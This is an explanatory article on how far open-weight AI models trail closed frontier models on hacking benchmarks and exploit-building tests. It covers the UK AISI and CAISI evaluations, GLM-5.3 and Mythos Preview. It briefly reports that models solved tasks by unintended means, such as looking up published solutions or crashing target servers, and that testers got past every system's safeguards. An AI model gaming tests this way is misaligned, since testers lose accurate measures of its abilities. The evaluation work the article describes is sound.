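# How far open-weight AI models trail closed frontier models on hacking and long agent tasks

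## What the comparison measures

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write and run computer programs, and the stronger ones can find flaws in software and attack simulated computer networks with little human help. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A closed model is available only through services its developer controls. Closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the best scores on hacking. Governments and security teams want to know how far open-weight models trail them on hacking and on other long tasks that take many steps with software tools, because a developer can monitor or withdraw a closed model but not a downloaded copy.

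### Open-weight and closed models

People often call downloadable models "open source", but most come without the training data and pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with the Chinese developer Z.ai. The framework stresses that a company can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back once others have copied them.

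*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 to itself in 2020 and much of the industry followed. The strongest models at hacking have been closed since testing began in 2023, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by UK AISI, the British government's AI testers. This is partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models (Nolan 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*), and publishing the weights would let any rival sell the same thing.

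The comparison also partly measures differences in computing power. In one week of August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and launched GPT-5 as a closed model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 13 times as many arithmetic operations as training gpt-oss-120b, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Chinese developers, who make most of today's leading open-weight models, have faced US export controls on advanced chips since 2022. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the resulting chip shortage makes open release more attractive to them because outside hosting companies then run the models on their own machines.

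Meta popularised open weights with its Llama family in 2023. Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models followed from China, and in early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described both as comparable to leading closed models in performance. gpt-oss was OpenAI's first open-weight release since 2019. Two other Chinese families, Z.ai's GLM and Moonshot AI's Kimi, lead the open-weight group on hacking in 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai judged its GLM-5.3 so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it held the weights back for two weeks of further safety work. A model's family name does not show whether its weights are open. Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through its own service, and Meta now mixes open and closed releases.

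Two government bodies publish most of the hacking tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was founded in 2023 and had studied more than 30 leading systems by the end of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026 and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

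AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones, while the trend charts in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compare American models with Chinese ones. CAISI counts a model as "frontier" if it beats every earlier model from the same country. In 2026 the two comparisons are nearly the same, because the best American models are closed and the best-known Chinese ones are open-weight. Exceptions include gpt-oss, which is American and open-weight, and Qwen3-Max, which is Chinese and closed.

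### How an agent attempts a security task

A model on its own only produces text. To let it act, testers put it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model instructions, tools (usually a command line on an isolated computer) and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. CAISI uses a simple scaffold, the ReAct agent that comes with AISI's testing software, Inspect.

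Take a capture-the-flag task, an exercise in which the agent has to recover a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task. The model writes down some reasoning and a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the record and sends the longer record back, and the model writes its next command. This goes on until the agent submits the right string, gives up or runs out of its token budget, the most text it may process in one attempt. (A token is a piece of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one.)

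Long tasks use up a token budget faster than their number of turns suggests, because the model processes the whole record again at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, ten turns require the model to process 55,000 tokens, and a hundred turns require about five million, some 90 times as many. CAISI reduces this effect by weighting tokens. It counts tokens the model writes in full, new input at 23% and total input, which includes all the rereading, at 2%, and it allows one million weighted tokens for each capture-the-flag challenge. AISI sets unweighted limits of 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks and 100 million on its simulated networks. The two bodies' token limits are therefore not directly comparable.

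The same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers run each task more than once. For its July 2026 comparison, UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed on each task, averaged over all the tasks. Its margin of error depends mostly on the number of tasks. CAISI put GLM-5.2 at 39.3%, give or take 2.9 points, on a set of 285 challenges. With 70 challenges, the same calculation gives a margin of up to about six points, so a difference of three or four points between two models on a 70-task test may be chance.

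The published averages also don't measure the chance of succeeding at least once, which is what matters to an attacker who can keep trying. An agent that solves a task on 30% of attempts will solve it at least once in five tries about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), if the attempts are independent.

Some tests give partial credit. AISI counts how many of the 32 steps of one simulated network attack an agent completes, so the gap between two models is a number of steps. On any test, the score depends on the model, its scaffold and budget, and how much effort testers put into drawing out its best performance (elicitation). A model that declines a task as harmful (a refusal) gets no credit for skill it may well have.

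### Points, odds and months

Suppose the best closed models score 30% on a test in January, 40% in March and 70% in April. An open-weight model released in June scores 40% on the same test.

The score gap is the difference between two models' success rates on the same test. If one model succeeds on 70% of tasks and the other on 40%, the gap is 30 points. The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. If an open-weight model released in June matches a closed model released in March, the lag is three months.

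If one closed model scores 40% in March and another scores 70% in April, an open-weight model that scores 40% in June is three months and 30 points behind. Had the April model scored 45%, the score gap would be five points, but the lag would still be three months, because the lag depends only on when closed models reached the open-weight model's score. The April jump may affect the lag later. If no open-weight model reaches 70% until the following January, the lag at that level will be nine months. When closed models barely improve, the lag can be long even though the score gap is small. If the best closed score rose only from 40% in March to 42% in December, an open-weight model that reached 40% in December would be nine months and two points behind.

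In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. AISI warned in July that the lag it had just measured did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar gains.

Percentage-point gaps in success rate also understate differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 40% to 70% halves the failure rate, while going from 65% to 95%, also 30 points, cuts it to a seventh. CAISI therefore also reports gaps in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Its statistical model, which comes from the scoring of human exams, gives each AI model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and sets the odds that the model solves the task at e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). The ratio of two models' odds on the same task depends only on their difference in ability, because the task's difficulty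 cancels out. CAISI scales that difference so that 400 points on its scale represent a tenfold increase in the odds.

On this scale the invented example looks as follows, if every task on the test is equally hard:

| Release | Model | Success rate | Odds of success | Compared with the June model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | closed | 30% | 0.43 | 77 points below |
| March | closed | 40% | 0.67 | level |
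| April | closed | 70% | 2.33 | 218 points above |
| June | open-weight | 40% | 0.67 | |

The step from 65% to 95% would be worth about 404 points, nearly twice the step from 40% to 70%.

The odds scale lets CAISI combine several tests into one number and place a model that has taken only some of them. Kimi K3's first position was based on a single set of 41 tasks, so UK AISI and CAISI gave it a wider margin of error. The scale relies on the strong assumption that all tasks can be ranked from easy to hard, in the same order for every model. If open-weight models do relatively well on short puzzles and relatively badly on long attacks, a single ability number averages the two and hides the difference. Epoch AI's capability index also uses points, but on its own scale, where eight points is roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

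Testers count the gap in months in at least three ways. In the December 2025 edition of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI measured how long it took for an open-weight model to match or pass each closed model. By that method, the June model in the example gives a wait of five months for the January model and three for the March model, but no open-weight model has yet matched the April model. An average of the finished waits therefore leaves out the April model, which open-weight models trail by the most. In July 2026, AISI instead started from the open-weight model and looked back to the closed model it resembled, which gives three months in the example.

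Epoch AI measures the lag back from the present, so it grows every month that no better open-weight model appears. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August, and counting back from then gives a lag of roughly four to five months.

The closed model used for comparison has to be one that led at its release. If a company also sold a cheap closed model that scored 40% in May, the open model from June would match it after one month, but the lag would still be three months because the frontier had passed 40% in March. Deciding what counts as a match also takes some judgement, since a gap of a few points may fall within the scores' margins of error.

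### Why AISI treats the lag as preparation time

While only closed models have an ability, their developers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw a model. Defenders can meanwhile use the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Once an open-weight model reaches that ability, anyone can run a private copy with its safeguards removed, where nobody can monitor it. UK AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare before an ability spreads without the same safeguards. In the invented example, defenders had from March to June to prepare for attacks at the 40% level, and in June they still have time to prepare for the 70% level. The 30-point score gap doesn't show how long either period lasts, so the lag in months is more useful to a security team planning its repairs.

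The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the safeguards on closed models hold in the meantime. They hold only in part, because by December 2025 AISI's testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had tried. The second is that something serious happens when the window ends. Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter on open models, doubts how serious it would be in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Earlier in the autumn, Lambert had argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that little had visibly changed. Lambert also argued that even an accidental release of Mythos itself would have sped up existing trends in hacking without starting a new kind of danger. By October 30, after a run of critical software flaws had come to light, Lambert largely stood by the argument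 but admitted to being nervous about it, and expected software companies to face an expensive period of adjustment.

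## Capture-the-flag and other single security tasks

The simplest way to compare models on hacking is to give them many separate tasks and count how many they solve. Each task involves one system and one or two skills, and most are capture-the-flag exercises. UK AISI and CAISI both publish these scores, and CAISI's go back to September 2025.

### The gap in 2025

That month CAISI published an evaluation comparing three open-weight DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with three closed American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4) and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The gap was widest on hacking and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model.

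The hacking scores came from two sets of tasks. Cybench consists of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions. In CVE-Bench, the agent faces a server whose software has a known flaw, and it must use that flaw to cause a specified effect, such as creating a particular file. (CVE is the name of the public catalogue of software flaws.) CAISI uses its own version of CVE-Bench, which mixes public tasks with private ones. In December 2025 CAISI added Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI had released the month before, and listed all the scores together:

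| Model | Weights | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| Opus 4 | closed | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss | open | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | 40.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | open | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | open | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | open | 16.7% | 26.7% |

GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss make the cleanest comparison, because OpenAI released both in the same week. GPT-5 led by 24 points on Cybench and 23 on CVE-Bench, so the 2025 gap between open and closed models was not just a gap between American and Chinese developers.

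The lag is harder to estimate from these scores. On Cybench, gpt-oss scored slightly higher than Opus 4, a closed model about three months older. On CVE-Bench, no open-weight model came within 15 points of either GPT-5 or Opus 4, so the lag can't be estimated from the table. Opus 4 trailed GPT-5 by 27 points on one benchmark and led it by one point on the other.

CAISI gave no margins of error for these scores, but the margins must be wide. With 40 tasks, the standard error can reach eight points. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench had 15 tasks when its staff reviewed the test records that November, so the standard error there could reach 13 points. Kimi K2 Thinking's 14-point lead over V3.1 on CVE-Bench amounts to about two tasks. CAISI called the model only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics.

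Some critics rejected the September report altogether. Hartford, who develops uncensored AI models and so has a stake in the matter, called it a political document in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* and objected that nobody outside CAISI could reproduce results from its private tests. The objection about private tests is fair, but it matters less for hacking than for the report as a whole, because V3.1 trailed the best American model by 34 points on Cybench, which is public, and by 30 on CVE-Bench, which is partly private.

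A different problem, success by unintended means, may have raised the closed models' scores. Hamin and Edelman, who work at CAISI, searched the institute's old test records and found such successes in at least 0.3% of Cybench attempts and 4.8% of CVE-Bench attempts. On Cybench, according to CAISI's fuller account, GPT-5 solved tasks three times by finding published solutions online, and OpenAI's older o3 did so once. The reviewers found no such case for DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528. On CVE-Bench, several models, including Opus 4, knocked the target server offline without using the flaw the task was meant to test.

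Discounting three solutions would lower GPT-5's score on the 40 Cybench tasks by 7.5 points if CAISI allowed one attempt per task, and by less if it allowed more. GPT-5 would still lead gpt-oss by at least 16 points. The reviewers warned that their search could have missed cases.

Neither set can distinguish between the best models any longer. In June 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* listed GPT-5.5 at 93.1% on CVE-Bench (Doroshenko, 2026), though under a different setup from CAISI's. CAISI now calls both sets historical and uses them only to help place models on its long-term trend.

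### UK AISI's 70 tasks

UK AISI sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. For its July 2026 comparison it used 70 tasks:

- 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst
- 25 for apprentices, with roughly one to three years in the field
- 19 for practitioners, with three to ten years
- 8 for experts, with more than ten years

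The tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare new models with those it had tested in earlier years.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models four months earlier, in February. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, scored about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. In AISI's unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025, open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

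AISI reports that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the February models at all four difficulty levels. This is good evidence for the easier tasks but weak evidence for the hardest, because there were only eight expert tasks. Each is worth 12.5 points and the standard error can reach 18 points, so a large difference between two models at expert level could easily go unnoticed. The expert tasks also have little effect on the average, since 43 of the 70 tasks are at the two lowest levels.

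AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt does not seem to have made open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. If closed models were better at using long attempts, a tight limit would hold them back more than open-weight models. AISI therefore reran all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

If anything, AISI thinks its results slightly understate what the open-weight models can do, because it did no special tuning to get their best performance.

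The matched models differ in cost, which a comparison at equal token budgets doesn't show. AISI compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. Roughly, someone could buy more than 40 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. On a task that V4 Pro solved only 5% of the time, 40 independent attempts would give it an 87% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts often run longer and cost more than successful ones, which would reduce this advantage.

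### CAISI's 285 harder challenges

CAISI replaced its 2025 tests with a larger, harder set. CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 hard capture-the-flag challenges from pwn.challenge, a cybersecurity platform developed by Arizona State University. The scores below come from CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, except those for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, which come from its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The May evaluation gave no margins of error for this test.

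| Model | Weights | Challenges solved | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 70.5% | 2.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 65.6% | 2.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | closed | 48.4% | 3.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | closed | 46% | not given |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 39.3% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | closed | 32% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 32% (estimate) | not given |

With a standard error of about three points, the true score is probably within about six points of the figure shown. GPT-5.5's five-point lead over Mythos Preview may be chance, but its 31-point lead over GLM-5.2 is nearly eight times the standard error of the difference, so chance cannot explain it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 two months after GPT-5.5 came out, but it failed about twice as many challenges.

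The comparison between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 is less clear. GLM-5.2 scored seven points lower, but two equally able models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten, assuming the scores are independent. CAISI judged the two models similar in hacking ability overall, based also on the older task sets and on ExploitBench, a test of building working exploits. UK AISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 using different tasks, which makes GLM-5.2's lag of about four months the firmest result from this kind of test.

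The best published score on these challenges rose by about 24 points between Opus 4.6 in February and GPT-5.5 in April. As a result, GLM-5.2 solved little more than half as many challenges as the leader, even though it was only about four months behind.

GLM-5.2 no longer leads the open-weight group. In September CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Kimi K3, released in July between the two GLM models, has no published score on the 285 challenges. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests on it because of how it was hosted.

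### Why the two institutes place DeepSeek V4 Pro differently

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro put the model about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5 from August 2025. UK AISI put the same model about five months behind, level with Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

AISI's figure covers only hacking, while CAISI's gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The choice of areas can change the measured lag. In CAISI's later assessment, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025 across all areas, a lag of six months, but its lag on hacking alone was four months.

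Scope may not explain the whole difference, though, because hacking was one of V4 Pro's weakest areas in CAISI's tests. It solved an estimated 32% of the capture-the-flag challenges, 14 percentage points less than Opus 4.6 and the same share as GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper closed model. CAISI's tables have no score for Opus 4.5, so they can't be used to check the match that AISI found.

The choice of tasks probably matters too. CAISI picked difficult challenges, while most of AISI's tasks are at the two easier levels. Suppose two models both solve all 43 of AISI's easier tasks, but one solves 60% of the 27 harder tasks and the other solves 40%. They differ by 20 points on the harder tasks but by less than eight overall. Each score has a standard error of up to six points, so a tester could conclude that the two models are equally capable.

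Token budgets are a poor explanation for the difference between AISI's and CAISI's results. An agent whose record grows by 1,000 tokens a turn, half of them written by the model, would reach AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens after about 70 turns. CAISI's limit of one million weighted tokens, which counts reread tokens at a reduced rate, would allow about 285 turns. In AISI's second run, with 50 million tokens, the same agent would have about 315 turns, slightly more than CAISI allows, and V4 Pro still matched Opus 4.5 in that run. Real agents vary in how much they write and read, but the example suggests that AISI's result would hold under a budget as generous as CAISI's.

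The strongest published objections concern CAISI's choice of tests. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argued that three of the nine tests produced most of V4 Pro's deficit: the capture-the-flag challenges, CAISI's private software test PortBench, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboard. They also pointed out that CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the capture-the-flag set and used its statistical model to predict the rest. The prediction will be wrong if V4 Pro is unusually good or bad at the type of challenge CAISI left out. In July, CAISI still marked the 32% as an estimate.

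Brand and Lambert preferred Epoch AI's general capability index, on which the gap has stayed between three and seven months since DeepSeek R1 appeared in January 2025. They also criticised CAISI and Epoch AI for running every model in the same simple scaffold instead of the software it was trained to work with. Brand, who wrote most of the passage, thinks open-weight models are close to closed ones in practice, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead.

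CAISI's evaluation says that it committed to its set of tests beforehand and did not choose any based on results. Selective testing was a concern because DeepSeek's own report, using a different set of tests, had placed V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

Committing to the nine tests in advance rules out picking ones that make V4 Pro look bad, but it doesn't show that they are a fair sample of what people use models for. Brand and Lambert are right that the gap comes from the three tests they singled out, since V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the other six. But several of those six were too easy to separate the models. Even GPT-5.4 mini scored at least 90% on all three mathematics tests. The three tests that Brand and Lambert singled out left the most room for a gap to appear.

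Two of the three, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, also use questions that developers could not easily have trained on. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 tests, found open-weight models roughly eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. The analysis covers general ability, but it gives some reason to trust the longer lags measured on unpublished questions. This reasoning does not apply to V4 Pro's capture-the-flag result, because CTF-Archive is public.

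For hacking, AISI's estimate that V4 Pro trails by five months is better supported than CAISI's figure of eight. AISI ran V4 Pro on all its tasks and checked the result with a larger budget, while CAISI's figure was not a measurement of hacking. The low capture-the-flag estimate still suggests that V4 Pro falls further behind on difficult challenges than AISI's average implies.

### What a capture-the-flag score leaves out

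Capture-the-flag challenges are designed to be solvable, so the agent knows that a flaw exists and that finding a particular string will prove it has succeeded. An attacker looking at ordinary software knows neither, and may spend weeks on a system that has no usable flaw. The agent can also make mistakes without being caught, because nobody is watching the target or trying to stop the attack.

Another weakness of old challenges is that players often publish their solutions after a competition, and these may end up in a model's training data. CAISI's reviewers could catch GPT-5 looking up a solution during a test because the search appeared in the record, but recalling a solution from training leaves no such trace. Testers can prevent lookups by cutting off internet access, but only new, unpublished challenges deal with both problems.

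The scores also count only complete solutions. An agent that identifies the flaw in one of CAISI's 285 challenges but fails at the last step gets the same zero as an agent that never finds it. Of two models with the same score, one could therefore be much closer to solving the remaining challenges. To measure partial progress, Cybench splits each task into smaller steps and reports how many a model completes. CAISI's ExploitBench scores also give partial credit for each stage of turning a known flaw into a working exploit.

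## Building working exploits

A flaw in a program is of little use to an attacker without an exploit, which is a program or input that uses the flaw to do something useful. Many flaws only make the software crash. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

Until spring 2026, public tests barely measured how well AI models could build working exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that no public test of exploit building was hard enough for Mythos Preview when the company announced it in April. Epoch AI pointed out that many older hacking tests had become too easy to show how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. In May, academic researchers published two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

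### How the two tests award credit

*ExploitBench* (2026), by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests whether models can exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code on web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a copy of V8 that still contains it, along with the patch that fixed it. Because the patch shows where the flaw is, the test doesn't measure the ability to find flaws.

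The model has 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can submit code to an automatic grader any number of times. The grader runs each submission and awards up to 16 flags, one for each ability the code demonstrates, and the model keeps the flags it earned from earlier submissions.

The flags are grouped into five tiers, from T5 (lowest) to T1 (highest). A model earns the lowest flags by running the flawed code and reproducing the crash. T3 requires some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage from a flaw. T2 requires escaping that sandbox. T1 requires control over what the program does next, and the last flag requires arbitrary code execution. For the upper tiers, the grader repeats the check with V8's memory arranged differently each time, so that a model can't pass with a lucky guess.

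The score is the percentage of all available flags that a model captures. A model that captured five of the 16 flags on each of the 41 flaws would score 31%, while one that captured all 16 on 13 flaws and none on the rest would score 32%. The second model would be far more useful to an attacker, so the number of flaws on which a model captures every flag matters as much as the score.

*ExploitGym* (2026) covers more kinds of software than ExploitBench and gives no partial credit. Researchers from four institutions, including UC Berkeley and Arizona State University, built it with help from security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its 898 flaws come from ordinary application programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it starts roughly where the lowest rungs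 of ExploitBench end. It succeeds only if it runs its own code on a separate target and uses that access to read a hidden string.

In ExploitGym's standard setup, each attempt lasts up to two hours, the target's optional defences are off, and each model runs in its developer's recommended scaffold. A second AI model then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw rather than an easier one nearby. Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview recovered the string on 226 tasks but used the intended flaw on only 157 of them, or 17% of the full set. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, recovered 36 strings, 15 of them through the intended flaw.

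### From May to July 2026

On ExploitBench in May, every model could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress inside V8's sandbox. Only Mythos Preview regularly escaped it. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, counting the best of six attempts at each. Only one other model did this, on two flaws, and it needed a proprietary scaffold. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but Cheng and colleagues report that Lee and Brumley checked the results and transcripts.

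In July, CAISI published scores from its own version of ExploitBench, including one for GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model at the time:

| Model | Weights | Score | Average flags per flaw (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 57.2% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 40.7% | 6.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | closed | 38.1% | 6.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 21.4% | 3.4 |

The closed models ran with their system-level safeguards (the filters that developers run around a model) switched off, so the filters did not lower their scores.

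GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 17 points on ExploitBench, compared with nine on CAISI's 285 capture-the-flag challenges. GPT-5.5 scored highest on those challenges but was more than 16 points behind Mythos Preview at building exploits.

CAISI gives standard errors of about one point for these scores, which is too small. The usual formula gives one point if 16 flags on each of 41 flaws over three attempts count as 1,968 independent results. But a model that gets stuck early on a flaw usually misses all the higher flags too, so the results are not independent. With only 41 flaws, the real uncertainty is several times larger, and the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 may be chance. The evidence that GLM-5.2 trails is stronger, because all the models faced the same flaws and a later test in Japan also put it well behind Opus 4.8.

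Kimi K3 narrowed the gap two weeks later, but only on steps short of arbitrary code execution. UK AISI and CAISI gave it a score of 32%, or about five flags per flaw, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

### GLM-5.3

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, about a month after Z.ai released the model. According to *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian security site SecurityLab, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models across its hacking tests. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, four months before GLM-5.3. Some of the American models are open only to selected users, and CAISI switched off the filters on the public versions of the others,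 so an ordinary customer of a closed model may have had less of an advantage over a GLM-5.3 user than the four months suggest.

GLM-5.3 scored about 9.8 flags per flaw, or 61%, in CAISI's ExploitBench test, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% in July, but the two figures may not be comparable, because GLM-5.3's counts only the best of three attempts at each flaw, while the July scores appear to average all three, judging by their standard errors. The same change in counting would explain why GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24% between two CAISI publications in July, though CAISI gave no reason for the increase.

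Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 directly against Mythos Preview, and on September 29 Fasano and colleagues reported that both could build complete exploits without human help. Antipov reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, two equally able models would differ by at least that much more than half the time. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Opus 4.6 and a small DeepSeek model all scored close to zero.

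Anthropic also ran a harder private test on 100 tasks from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for finding flaws in open-source programs. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of runs and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed on every task. There were too few successes to tell which of the two stronger models is better, but both outperformed the older models on software other than V8.

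Both comparisons used known flaws. In another experiment, an Anthropic researcher left GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in a popular browser that Anthropic did not name. Within a day, the model had found several previously unknown flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that let a web page read files on a visitor's computer. One experiment can't give a success rate, but *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) also reported that GLM-5.3 could exploit recent versions of Firefox.

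Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its post also argued that GLM-5.3's safeguards were too weak. Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate GLM-5.3's abilities. A dangerous open-weight rival supports its decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview, but a rival that nearly equals Mythos Preview makes that model less valuable. A result from a tester with no model to sell is therefore useful.

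In an October report, Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government technology agency, compared GLM-5.2 with two closed Claude models and concluded that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, with one attempt at each flaw and a limit of 300 turns, and published the results on October 30.

The first run gave GLM-5.3 an average of only 0.61 flags out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. When the institute checked the records, it found that GLM-5.3 had never called the grader on 32 of the 41 flaws, so any exploit it had built there earned nothing. The scaffold had also been losing most of the model's reasoning between turns. The institute changed three settings that controlled how the scaffold handled this reasoning, and ran both GLM models again:

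| Model | Weights | Average flags (of 16) | Flaws where it reached T3 or higher | Flaws where it reached T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | open | 8.34 | 31 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | closed | 5.22 | 19 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 3.37 | 5 | 0 |

GLM-5.3's average was about two and a half times its predecessor's, and it achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of its eight T1 flaws. At Anthropic's success rate of 50 in 410, 41 attempts would produce about five successes, so the Japanese result agrees well with Anthropic's. GLM-5.2's average equals 21.0%, very close to CAISI's first July figure, which fits the idea that CAISI got 24% by counting the best attempt.

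GLM-5.3's lead over Opus 4.8 is less certain because the institute did not rerun Opus 4.8 after changing the settings. CAISI's July score for Opus 4.8, 38.1%, is equivalent to 6.1 flags per flaw, nearly one more than the institute measured. GLM-5.3 would still lead by more than two flags per flaw against that higher score.

The institute also estimated that all 41 attempts with GLM-5.3 would cost $679 at the listed price, or about $97 for each exploit that achieved arbitrary code execution. GLM-5.3 used more tokens than Opus 4.8 to reach the first rung of the ladder but cost about half as much on average ($3.70 against $7.26) because its tokens were cheaper.

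According to Antipov, Z.ai said that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share the same base model, and that GLM-5.3's gains came from further training in new practice environments and on longer sequences of tasks. The company also said that hacking ability had grown faster than it expected. If a developer can make such a large gain without training a new base model, an open-weight model's score can be outdated within weeks.

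### What the exploits would do outside the test

An attacker whose exploit earns all 16 flags would still have to get past a browser's other defences to control someone's computer. The Japanese institute pointed out that ExploitBench runs V8 on its own, without the protections that surround it in a real browser. Cheng and colleagues compared the top result to taking over one browser tab.

As with old capture-the-flag challenges, the models may have seen solutions in training, and the institute could not tell how much GLM-5.3 relied on them. There is some evidence that Mythos Preview did original work. On one flaw, the public exploits succeeded only some of the time, while the model built one that succeeded almost every time. Lee said there was no public information on the model's specific approach, which Lee had privately discussed with the writer of a public exploit and dismissed as too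 complex. This is one case out of 41, and it does not involve GLM-5.3.

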